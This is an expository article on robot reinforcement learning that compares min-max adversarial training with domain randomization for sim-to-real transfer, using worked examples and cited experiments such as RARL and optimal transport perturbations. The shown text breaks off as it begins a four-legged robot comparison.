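# Min-max robust training versus averaging over randomly sampled systems

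## Two objectives for training on an uncertain system

Min-max training and domain randomization both prepare a policy for a machine whose physical properties its designers know only roughly. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to its actions; control theorists call it a controller. Both methods are used mostly in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error under a numerical reward, and both train the policy in a simulator on many versions of the machine. Domain randomization draws the versions at random and maximises the policy's average score over them, while min-max training maximises the policy's score on the worst version within a stated range. The choice matters a good deal in robotics, which relies heavily on sim-to-real transfer, where engineers train a policy in simulation and then run it on hardware.

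### Why one simulated system is not enough

Simulated trials cost little and don't damage hardware, but every simulator is inaccurate in some way. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) attribute this mismatch, which roboticists call the reality gap, to omitted physical effects, badly estimated parameters, and the discrete time steps of numerical solvers. Their standard example is friction, which simulators often underestimate. A policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot.

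The errors can be large. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports that RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, gives a hammer a mass of 1 g, when the real one weighs 600 g. Other errors come from effects that simulators leave out, so there is no wrong value to correct. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on dexterous robot hands, lists play in the gears, static friction and delays in motor response among these effects. As a result, the same command produces a different force and motion on the real hand.

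Learning tends to make the problem worse because a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025). Feedback also tends to make it worse, because "errors snowball" (*Physical AI*, 2026) when an early error takes the robot into a state that its training data did not cover and its next action is worse.

A policy's score in simulation may give little warning that it will fail on a physical robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one policy with all randomization and noise switched off. In simulation it averaged 2.6 m/s, slightly slower than its randomized counterpart, and stayed upright about as often. On the physical robot, policies trained this way vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Because the test removed the noise and the varied physics together, it doesn't show which of the two had been preventing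 these failures.

### The uncertainty set and the two objectives

The common remedy is to treat the simulator as a family of systems. The system parameters ξ are the numbers that determine how a simulated system behaves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual ones: mass and its distribution, friction and contact, actuator strength and delay, sensor bias and noise, and outside disturbances. The uncertainty set Ξ contains every ξ that the policy is meant to withstand.

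The set Ξ can be small and simple. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) varies two numbers for a simulated one-legged hopper, a multiplier on torso mass and a multiplier on friction, each between 0.7 and 1.3, so its Ξ is a square. The set can also be very wide. In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), the torso mass of a humanoid ranges from 0.1 to 16.0, a factor of 160. Mechanisms missing from the simulator are a harder problem. If the simulator doesn't model gear play, no value of ξ will add it, and neither way of training can count on covering it.

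Let J(π, ξ) be the return, the total reward that policy π collects in an episode on system ξ. (Where chance enters within the episode, J is the expected total, and most authors discount later rewards by a factor γ per step.) Domain randomization needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution P over Ξ, and solves

max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

In words: find the policy with the highest average return when P deals out the systems. Min-max training solves

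max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ).

This objective seeks the policy whose return on its own worst system is as high as possible. The worst system depends on the policy, so the inner minimum has to be updated as the policy changes. The name "min-max" comes from control theory, where the objective is usually written in terms of cost. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, where the policy minimises the largest expected cost. When the objective is written in terms of reward, the same idea becomes max-min.

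The first objective is simple to implement. At the start of each episode the trainer draws ξ, most often uniformly from Ξ, sets the simulator accordingly, runs the policy and applies an ordinary learning update. *GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example, a quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. One policy was trained on fixed parameters, and the other while the mass, inertia and motor time constants changed every ten episodes, each within 10% of its nominal value. The randomized policy did slightly worse during training, with a reward of 398 against 428. On 1,000 simulated test episodes with randomized parameters, it scored 643 and the fixed policy 440. The comparison was done only in simulation, and the spread around 643 was 232, so the randomized policy may well have done badly on some individual systems despite its higher average. Zouitine and colleagues state that domain randomization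 does not optimise worst-case performance, though they grant that it has a convincing record in applications.

### Ten systems and two policies

The two objectives can favor different policies. For example, suppose Ξ contains ten systems. Policy A scores 100 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. Policy B scores 80 on all ten.

| | Systems 1 to 9 | System 10 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
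| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Policy B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose policy A scores 100 on nine of ten systems and 0 on the tenth, while policy B scores 80 on all ten. If the systems are equally likely, domain randomization selects A because its average is 90, compared with 80 for B. Min-max training selects B because its worst score is 80, compared with 0 for A. Each choice is correct for its objective. Vinitsky and colleagues warn about the kind of trade A makes, noting that a policy with a good average over simulated systems need not be robust.

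The two verdicts depend on different inputs, both open to doubt. The average depends on the weights in P. If the tenth system has probability p, policy A averages 100(1 − p), so it beats B only when p is below 20%. A trainer who samples uniformly sets p at 10%, perhaps only for convenience. The minimum depends on which systems are in Ξ, not on their weights. B wins whether the tenth system is one machine in ten or one in a million, but if the trainer excludes it from Ξ as implausible, A wins, 100 to 80.

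Widening the range has drawbacks under both objectives. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider P covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious. For the worst-case objective, Schott and colleagues describe how the policy drifts towards choosing every action with equal probability in every state as the set of allowed perturbations grows without limit.

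### What is optimised, and how the cases are found

Arguments about min-max training and averaging often conflate two choices that an engineer can make separately: whether to maximise the average or the minimum return, and how to find systems to train on. The simplest way to find systems is to sample them at random. The alternative is to learn which systems to train on, for example with an adversary, which is a second learner or an optimised parameter vector that sets the system or disturbance so as to lower the policy's return.

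All four combinations exist.

| | Random sampling finds the cases | A learned search finds the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Policy maximises an average | Domain randomization | A learned sampler that feeds an averaging learner (Active Domain Randomization) |
| Policy maximises the minimum, or a softened version of it | CVaR on sampled systems (EPOpt) | A learned adversary (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) |

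Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a stated fraction of cases, taken from the worst. In the ten-system example, the worst 10% is the tenth system alone, so CVaR equals the minimum. In the opposite corner of the table, a learned sampler selects the parameters the policy trains on, and the policy still maximises its average return over them. This average differs from the one under the original P because the sampler has changed the distribution of parameters.

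This separation matters when interpreting experiments, because comparing domain randomization with a learned adversary changes both the objective and the search, and sometimes the uncertainty set too. In the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, the adversary adds its own actions to the robot's, and they acknowledge that these added actions cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction. Their domain randomization baseline draws mass and friction directly from the same ranges they use for validation. If the policy trained against the adversary performs worse, the reason may be the adversary's limited means rather than the max-min objective.

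Random search can also fail. Twenty uniform draws from the ten systems miss the tenth about 12% of the time, and a CVaR learner that never samples the tenth system will choose A even though its objective is cautious.

### Whether the unknown can change during an episode

So far we have considered fixed-per-episode uncertainty, where ξ is chosen once and stays the same until the episode ends, like the mass of a robot's torso. Under per-step uncertainty, the disturbance or the system may change at every time step, as gusts of wind do.

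Domain randomization nearly always takes the first form. Muratore and colleagues call randomization per episode the most common approach, "without a rigorous theoretical justification", but there are good practical reasons for it. Redrawing the parameters at every step greatly increases the variance of training and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, the side lengths of cubes in a stack change individually. Unless the simulator also moves the cubes, they lose contact or overlap, and if it moves them at every step, the stack jitters for no physical reason. Random forces are easier to apply at every step, and some methods do this.

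Min-max theory usually starts from the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The robust version replaces that single table with a set of possible tables and asks for the policy with the best worst-case return over the set. The standard method of solution computes a value V(s) for each state by repeating a one-step worst-case update:

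V(s) ← max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

For each action a, the inner minimum picks the transition probabilities in the allowed set 𝒫(s, a) that lead to the worst next states s′. The outer maximum then picks the action with the best worst case. This update assumes that the adversary can choose separately for every state-action pair, a property called rectangularity. A single unknown friction coefficient breaks the assumption because it affects every state at once. If applied anyway, the update would guard against a floor that is slippery in one state and sticky in the next. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that without some such independence, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

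A pest-control example in Petrik's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how much a small model error can cost, and how much that cost depends on the adversary's freedom. The best spraying policy for the estimated insect population model earned $8,820 on that model, but lost $6,725 under errors in the transition probabilities that summed to at most 0.05. A policy built to withstand errors of up to that size, chosen separately for each state and action, earned $7,125 on the estimated model and lost $27 in the worst case. Petrik then made the adversary spread the same 0.05 over all the actions in a state, without seeing which action the policy takes. The robust policy for this weaker adversary earned $7,306 on the estimated model and $3,942 in the worst case.

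Whether the model stays fixed during an episode can matter even more than whether the objective uses the average or the minimum. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example with two possible models. The agent picks one of two actions from a starting state. In the first model, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. In the second model, the actions swap roles. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. Without memory, the best worst-case policy picks either action with equal probability each time, for a return of γ/(2(1 − γ²)), or about 2.37 when γ is 0.9. If the model is fixed for the episode, a policy with memory can choose at random once, see which state it reaches, and pick the right action from then on. Its return is about 4.29 under either model.

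If the adversary can switch models at each visit, memory is useless, the coin is again the best policy, and the return falls back to 2.37. If the adversary can also see the action first, it can send the agent to the bad state every time, and the return is 0. Replacing the adversary with a fair random draw gives 4.29 when the model is drawn once per episode and 2.37 when it is redrawn at each visit. In this example, the average and the minimum agree both when the model is fixed and when it can change at each visit, provided the adversary can't see the action first. The difference between 4.29 and 2.37 depends entirely on whether the model stays fixed long enough for the policy to identify it.

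The same possibility applies to the ten systems. They form what Suilen and colleagues call a multi-environment Markov decision process, a finite list of systems of which one applies throughout. The best robust policy for such a list generally needs memory. Suppose a third policy could recognise the tenth system from its first few movements, before any lasting harm, and otherwise behave like A. It would score close to 100 on nine systems and close to 80 on the tenth, so its average would be higher than A's and its minimum nearly as high as B's.

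## The case for training against the worst case

A policy can recognise the tenth system in time only if mistakes in its first few movements do no lasting harm. A robot that falls on its first step doesn't get that chance, so its designer must choose between policy A, with the higher average, and policy B, with the higher minimum. Advocates of min-max training give four arguments for B. First, a high average can hide rare disasters. Second, a worst-case score holds whatever the true mix of systems is. Third, random draws seldom produce the most damaging disturbances, so it is worth training an adversary to look for them. Fourth, an adversary can help decide what to randomise.

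### Rare failures behind a high average

A high average return limits how many systems a policy can fail on completely, but it doesn't rule out such failures. If returns run from 0 to 100, a policy that averages 99.9 could still score 0 on one system in a thousand. Eysenbach (2021) notes in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the policy with the highest average may earn very little in a small fraction of environments.

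In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) accept averaging where engineers know, or can check, that average performance in training carries over to real use. They think averaging can be unacceptable where safety, regulation or a critical mission requires good performance in environments that carry little weight in the average, and where nobody can test the policy well enough beforehand. The lack of testing matters as much as the danger, because a factory that can test every robot before shipping will catch the tenth system, where A fails, and A is the better product on the other nine. Without such a test, the factory would first learn of the failure from an accident.

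A supporter of averaging can reply that A's return on the tenth system should be far below 0 if failure there means a wrecked robot or an injured person. At −1,000, A's average falls to −10, and averaging also selects B. But the designer must then put a number on the harm and know how often the tenth system occurs. Even at −1,000, averaging selects A again if the tenth system's share drops below about 1.8%. Min-max training doesn't require an estimate of that share, and it selects B whenever failure scores below 80, no matter how far below.

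### A floor under every distribution

The second argument is a small theorem. Let v be the lowest return of policy π over the uncertainty set Ξ, and let Q be any probability distribution over Ξ. Then:

J(π, ξ) ≥ v for every ξ in Ξ, by the definition of v.

So E[ J(π, ξ) ] ≥ E[ v ] = v, with ξ drawn from Q.

The proof holds for any Q, so the policy averages at least v under every distribution on the set. No higher lower bound is possible, because the average is exactly v when Q puts all its weight on the worst system. Min-max training therefore finds the policy with the highest worst-case average over all these distributions.

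The guarantee is attractive because the weights in P are often little more than a guess and, as Eysenbach notes, the same policy scores higher under domain randomization when the mix contains more easy tasks.

However, if the ten systems really are equally likely, choosing B for its guarantee lowers average return by 10 points. J is also an average over any randomness within an episode, so a policy with a floor of 80 can still have some very bad episodes, even on an easy system.

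### The origin in robust control

The worst-case approach is older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. It comes from robust control, a branch of control theory that developed from the late 1970s, partly in response to a weakness in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. LQG control assumes an exact linear model of the machine, with random noise in its motion and sensors. The controller estimates the machine's state from the sensor readings and chooses commands that minimise the expected cost.

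A controller's margins measure how far the strength or timing of the feedback can depart from the model before the machine becomes unstable. Theory guarantees good margins for controllers that observe the whole state directly. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee for LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements. Doyle's counterexample is a machine with only two state variables, where he could make the tolerable error as small as he liked by changing the noise level and the weights in the cost.

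*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version of this example. The optimal controller tolerates an actuator up to 0.07% stronger than the model assumes, or about 2% weaker, and a phase shift of up to 0.07 degrees either way. Outside those ranges the machine becomes unstable. No real actuator matches its model that closely, so the controller would be useless in practice.

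Such problems helped to motivate H-infinity control, which designs for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. An H-infinity controller satisfies a condition of the form

energy of the error ≤ g² × energy of the disturbance, for every disturbance,

and the designer tries to make g as small as possible. The problem is equivalent to a game in which nature picks the disturbance to do the most harm. As *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) recounts, Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2005, with an adversarial agent that plays against the controller.

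Doyle's example supports including model error in the design, which both schools do. It is sometimes taken as evidence against averaging, but LQG control averages over noise on a single model, whereas domain randomization averages over models. If the designer had also randomised the actuator's strength by a few per cent, the fault would have shown up, because the cost function grows without limit when the machine is unstable, so even a small share of unstable cases dominates the average. The argument for preparing for the worst error has to rest on something else, such as the guarantee above or the difficulty of finding harmful disturbances by chance.

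### Searching for the damaging disturbances

Random sampling is a poor way to find a harmful disturbance when the disturbance can change at every time step. Suppose something pushes a robot left or right with one unit of force at each of 100 steps. If a coin flip determines the direction of each push, the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 10 units. An adversary that always pushes the same way reaches 100 units. Coin flips would produce 100 pushes in the same direction about once in 6 × 10²⁹ episodes.

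*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) shows the contrast on a more realistic task, in which the right arm tries to pick up a block and the left arm can get in its way. The experimenters trained one policy for the right arm against a left arm that was also learning, and compared it with an ordinarily trained policy. The left arm learned to put itself between the right arm and the block, and to reach the block first and push it off the table, which an arm moving at random would rarely do. Against this opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time and the ordinary policy about 30%. The two policies performed almost equally well when the left arm moved at random, so a test with random movements would have missed the ordinary policy's weakness.

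The experiment is less informative about training with random movements because the comparison policy came from ordinary training. And the 50% figure comes from the kind of opponent the policy had trained against.

Random sampling also does better when the designer knows what to sample. To prepare a robot for steady wind, for example, the trainer can draw one wind direction per episode and hold it throughout. The adversary's advantage is that it can find harmful patterns the designer didn't think to include.

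### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this approach with neural networks, RARL. Pinto and colleagues object to averaging over models because it ignores risk and assumes a known distribution of model parameters, and they expect many of the resulting policies to fail in a different environment. They also think it is infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and use. They instead treat modelling errors as extra forces. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the feet that opposes the motion.

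Two neural networks learn together: a protagonist, which controls the robot, and an adversary, which applies forces at points the designers have chosen. At each time step, both networks observe the state and act simultaneously. The protagonist then receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum.

Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary, run episodes with both networks acting, and update the protagonist for a set number of rounds to raise its return.
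2. Freeze the protagonist, run new episodes, and update the adversary for a set number of rounds to lower that return.
3. Repeat both steps, for 100 iterations on the simplest task and 500 on the others.

Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units and are trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The adversary's maximum force determines how harsh the training is. Pinto and colleagues compare it to the fraction of cases in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the protagonist train on a worse tail of outcomes. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training. Too much force makes learning unstable, and in the extreme the protagonist can never succeed.

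"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, RARL, on five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs per task from different random starting points. The next table compares the best policy from ordinary TRPO with the best from RARL, both evaluated without an adversary. Each score is an average return with one standard deviation.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes in training | Ordinary training | RARL |
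|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer with three links | Centre of the swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper with one leg | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best RARL policy scored 7% higher on the half-cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but about 1% lower on the swimmer and the hopper. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL scored higher on all four of the harder tasks. This is surprising, since one would expect a robust policy to score somewhat lower on the undisturbed system. Perhaps the pushes helped the robot learn by moving it into states it would otherwise have seldom visited. Random pushes might have done the same, but the experiment did not test them.

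In the more relevant tests, Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at the simulator's standard mass and friction, then varied both. As friction moved away from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their return, while the RARL policies lost less. When mass and friction changed together, RARL scored higher for most combinations on both the hopper and the half-cheetah. Training against forces therefore also helped with changes in physical parameters that were absent from training. In another test, a new adversary learned to disturb each finished policy. RARL again did better, though it had the advantage of having trained against similar adversaries.

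The adversary's behaviour was also easy to interpret. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, it pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. On the hopper, it pushed sideways while the robot was in the air and against gravity while the foot was on the ground. The push against gravity reduced the friction under the foot, which came close to simulating a slippery floor with force alone.

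All of these comparisons are against ordinary training on a single system, so they show that an adversary can be better than no preparation, but not that it is better than domain randomization. RARL also hasn't become the usual practice since 2017. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls domain randomization the dominant remedy for the gap between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* lists adversarial training as one option among several, and credits it with reducing errors in actuation, perception and dynamics, and randomization with reducing every kind of error. Recent humanoid training still uses random pushes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), the strongest setting pushes the robot every one to three seconds, while the simulator also randomizes mass, friction, motor gains and delay. Two of the three learning algorithms tested coped with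 these pushes, and the third struggled.

### Less work on choosing the ranges

Domain randomization requires the designer to decide which parameters to vary, over what ranges and with what weights. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that a learned adversary is easier to automate because the designer only has to specify how it may interfere.

They also found a case where randomizing over a reasonable-looking range made the policy worse. They trained a half-cheetah with friction drawn from 0.1 to 0.9 and a mass multiplier drawn from 0.5 to 1.5, and tested it over the same ranges. The randomized policy averaged 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomization and 6,323 for one trained against five adversaries. The randomized policy did well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. When they changed the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization gave the most robust policy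 of those compared.

The policy trained without randomization had a higher average over the same systems, so the learner trained with randomization had failed to maximise its own objective. This result therefore doesn't count against the average as an objective, and Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame optimisation. The practical lesson for an engineer is much the same either way, because the choice of range decided whether domain randomization came first or last, and nothing in the method indicated which would happen.

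The adversary saves only some of this work. In RARL, the designers chose which points on the body to push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets the designer aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. The choice may matter a great deal. Vinitsky and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a single adversary that added its actions to the robot's own, and they suspect that the carefully chosen push points explain RARL's better results.

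### Safety limits under changed conditions

The comparison in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) tests the first argument more directly, because it scores safety separately from reward. The researchers trained policies to maximise reward while keeping an expected cost within a budget. The policy incurs a cost of 1 at each unsafe time step, for example when a joint moves too fast, and the budget is 100 for an episode of 1,000 steps. They used five simulated tasks with a cart and pole, a walker and a four-legged robot. At test time they varied one physical parameter for each robot: the length of the pole, or the length or density of the torso.

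Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) trains on one unmodified system. After the policy has acted, OTP alters each recorded change of state slightly, by about 2% on average, in the direction that most reduces future reward or most raises future cost. The learner then evaluates its policy as if these worse outcomes had happened. The uncertainty is per-step, since each transition can be altered differently. A second robust method let an adversary choose the robot's action a small percentage of the time to try to raise the cost.

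The results below combine all tasks and test conditions. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary safe training, which optimises for one system only.

| Training method | Test cases within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization over the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
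| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Domain randomization earned the highest reward but broke the safety limit in 24% of cases, against 13% for OTP. Queeney and colleagues think this is likely because domain randomization optimises average performance over its training systems. The average can stay within the safety limit even when some systems far exceed it. They also tried a method that guards against the worst distribution over models instead of the worst model. Its results fell between the other two, with the limit broken in 20% of cases and a reward of 1.08.

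Randomisation lost almost all its benefit when the ranges were chosen for the wrong parameter. In that row of the table, the trainer randomised the pole's mass or the contact friction, while the test varied length or density. OTP also had no information about which parameter would change, but it kept 87% of cases safe.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Domain randomization trained on only the middle half of each test range. For example, it trained on walker torsos 0.20 to 0.40 long and was tested on torsos 0.10 to 0.50 long. Some of its failures may come from lengths outside its training range, but the combined figures don't separate these from failures inside it. The robust methods trained without any variation in length, which makes their results more impressive, but they trained against a different kind of uncertainty. No method in the table maximised worst-case performance over the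 same lengths that domain randomization sampled. The results therefore support these particular robust methods where safety is the priority, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the worst-case objective itself.

The adversary's interventions also caused unsafe behaviour while the four-legged robot was training, which led to the highest training cost of the methods compared. This matters little in a simulator but a lot if the robot is learning on real hardware. OTP avoids the problem by altering only the recorded data.

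### What the guarantee depends on

The obvious objection to worst-case training is that the guarantee covers only the systems in Ξ. Lanier and colleagues, who favour this kind of training, acknowledge that the floor applies only to variations the adversary can produce. If the set is too small, the policy is exposed to ordinary conditions outside it. If the set is too large, the policy becomes overcautious, especially when some systems in the set are impossible to control. In theory, OTP is safe for every model in its uncertainty set, yet it broke the safety limit in 13% of test cases. Queeney and colleagues had not expected the guarantee to hold in every test, since they did not design the test conditions to lie inside that set.

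Neither min-max training nor domain randomization guarantees performance on systems outside the set Ξ, but min-max training needs one assumption fewer because the designer doesn't have to choose a distribution P over that set. However, it depends more heavily on the choice of Ξ, since a single implausible system in the set can determine the minimum. The designer therefore has to set the boundary of Ξ much more carefully than with domain randomization.

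The guarantee also depends on solving the optimisation problem, which requires finding a good policy and finding that policy's worst system. If training finds a mediocre policy but correctly identifies its worst system, v is lower than it could have been but is still a valid floor. If training misses the worst system, the reported v is too high and the guarantee is false. Training with a learned adversary is prone to this second error, because a policy can score well when its adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues found policies that did well against their own adversary but badly against adversaries from other training runs. With one or two uncertain parameters, an engineer can check v by testing a fine grid of systems, but the grid soon becomes too large to test as parameters are added.

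Maximum entropy reinforcement learning can guarantee a minimum level of performance without searching for the worst system. It rewards a policy for acting as randomly as it can while still doing its task. Eysenbach and his collaborators proved that this objective is a lower bound on a worst-case objective over a particular set of disturbances, so raising it also raises the guaranteed minimum. In their test, a robot inserted a peg while the experimenters moved the hole to make it fail. Ordinary and maximum entropy policies both coped with shifts of up to 1 cm. With shifts of up to 2 cm, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. The drawback is that the weight on randomness determines the set of disturbances. An engineer can enlarge the set by raising that weight, but can't directly specify that the torso may be 30% heavier.

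## The case for sampling systems and optimising the average

An engineer who expects a robot's torso to be up to 30% heavier can add that range to a domain-randomized simulator without changing the learning algorithm. This convenience explains some of the method's popularity, but its supporters have more important arguments. Averaging can use what engineers know about which systems are likely, and it doesn't lower performance on every ordinary machine to protect an improbable one. It also has a long record on physical robots, and a 2025 analysis suggests that, for a simple class of control problems, it makes better use of plentiful data than worst-case design.

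### Ordinary reinforcement learning with one more random draw

Muratore and colleagues identify the average over systems as the key difference between domain randomization and standard reinforcement learning. This extra average is easy to handle because P does not depend on the policy. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy that raises the return fastest, can therefore move inside the average:

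gradient of E[ J(π, ξ) ] = E[ gradient of J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

An update computed on one randomly drawn system is noisy, but in expectation it moves in the direction that improves average performance. Training doesn't require identifying which systems are hard.

The minimum has no such property. If the tenth system is the worst, an update on the third system could raise the minimum only as a side effect, and may lower it.

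Averaging also works with whatever learning algorithm an engineer already uses. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) combined it with three very different algorithms. PPO learns only from episodes its latest policy has just produced, SAC reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the system and plans with it. Randomization could help all three and didn't consistently favour any of them.

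Their timing results show why needing many samples matters less than it once did. PPO needed more simulated experience than the other two algorithms, but it ran 2,048 simulators in parallel and often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time. Each parallel simulator can hold a different system, so training on many systems need not take much longer than training on one. The other two algorithms ran in their standard single-simulator form, so the comparison favours PPO's usual parallel setup rather than the algorithm itself.

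### Using knowledge about likely values

Engineers usually know more about a parameter than just its limits. Muratore and colleagues note that experiments on the physical robot can give an estimate of each parameter and the uncertainty of that estimate, which together define a normal distribution. Domain randomization can use this distribution directly as P. For min-max training, the engineer has to convert it into a set and choose where the set ends.

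The cut-off chosen for a parameter's range can affect a policy's minimum return much more than its average. Suppose a robot's torso is measured at 10 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. A cut-off at three standard deviations gives a range of 9.4 to 10.6 kg, which leaves out about 0.27% of the probability. A cut-off at five gives 9 to 11 kg. If returns run from 0 to 100, widening the range from three standard deviations to five changes any policy's average by at most 0.27 points. The same change can lower a policy's minimum from 80 to 0 if the robot topples at 11 kg.

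The argument is only as good as the measurements used to choose the distribution P. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) observe that earlier projects chose their distributions by hand, presumably from experience and by trial and error.

### The cost of protecting one unlikely system

Policy B scores much lower overall than policy A when the tenth system is rare. If a company sells 1,000 robots, of which ten resemble the tenth system, the fleet scores 99,000 points with policy A and 80,000 with policy B. Min-max training still selects B, which lowers the scores of 990 robots by 20 points each to raise those of the other ten.

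A harsher score for failure can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example, but in this fleet B has the higher average only if that score is below −1,900. The average is a natural objective when returns add up across many machines and the reward reflects how bad a failure really is. It is much harder to defend for a single machine when nobody can quantify how bad its failure would be.

The minimum is also a poor objective when every policy does badly on one system in the uncertainty set. If we add an eleventh system on which no policy can score more than 5, every policy has a minimum of 5 or less. A policy that scores 5 on all eleven systems then ties for the best minimum with one that scores 5 on the eleventh and 100 on the rest, even though their averages are 5 and about 91.

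### The record on physical robots

Randomized simulation is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics, in 1995, using random noise added to the simulated sensors and actuators during learning. In 1997 Jakobi proposed that a controller that works reliably in such a simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. That is far too optimistic for a simulator that leaves out gear play or motor delay, but later methods still randomize the simulation, varying its physical parameters directly instead of only adding noise.

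Peng and colleagues did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018) to train a robot arm to push objects. According to Vuong and colleagues, the randomized quantities included the masses and damping coefficients of the arm's links, and the policy trained in simulation then worked on the real arm.

In 2019 OpenAI applied the approach to a much harder problem, a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. Its method, automatic domain randomization, widened the randomization ranges as the policy became more competent, so the engineers didn't have to fix the final ranges in advance. OpenAI also disturbed the hand using an untrained neural network with random weights. Because a network's output depends on its input, these disturbances can have a pattern that purely random pushes lack. But the design doesn't steer them towards harm, so this is a form of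 random sampling rather than an adversary in the sense of RARL.

By 2025 and 2026 the method had become routine. The humanoid training and the trail-racing bicycle described earlier both used it.

Averaging has been good enough to transfer many kinds of policy from simulation to real robots. These successes are weaker evidence that averaging is better than min-max training, because a success with one method doesn't show how the other would have done on the same robot. Failed transfers are also less likely to be published.

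### A comparison on a four-legged robot

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) applied both approaches to the same robot in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*. They trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, to stand and to walk.

Their own method trains on a single simulated system and adds a penalty, called a regulariser, to the learning target. When the learner estimates an action's value, it subtracts an amount that grows with how sensitive the future value is to small changes in the next state. For small errors, this penalty approximates the worst loss within a small uncertainty set. The method is adversarial because it stretches the set in the directions to which the policy's value is most sensitive. The uncertainty is per-step because the learner recomputes the set at each transition.

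For domain randomization, the researchers drew the robot's properties from these ranges:

| Property | Adversarial regulariser and ordinary training | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 12 kg | 10 to 14 kg |
| Centre of mass | 0 cm | −0.2 to 0.2 cm |
| Motor strength, relative to default | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Motor friction (Nms/rad) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Sensor delay | 0 ms | 0 to 40 ms |

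They also randomized the starting position. Each finished policy then ran for 50 episodes on the real robot without further learning.

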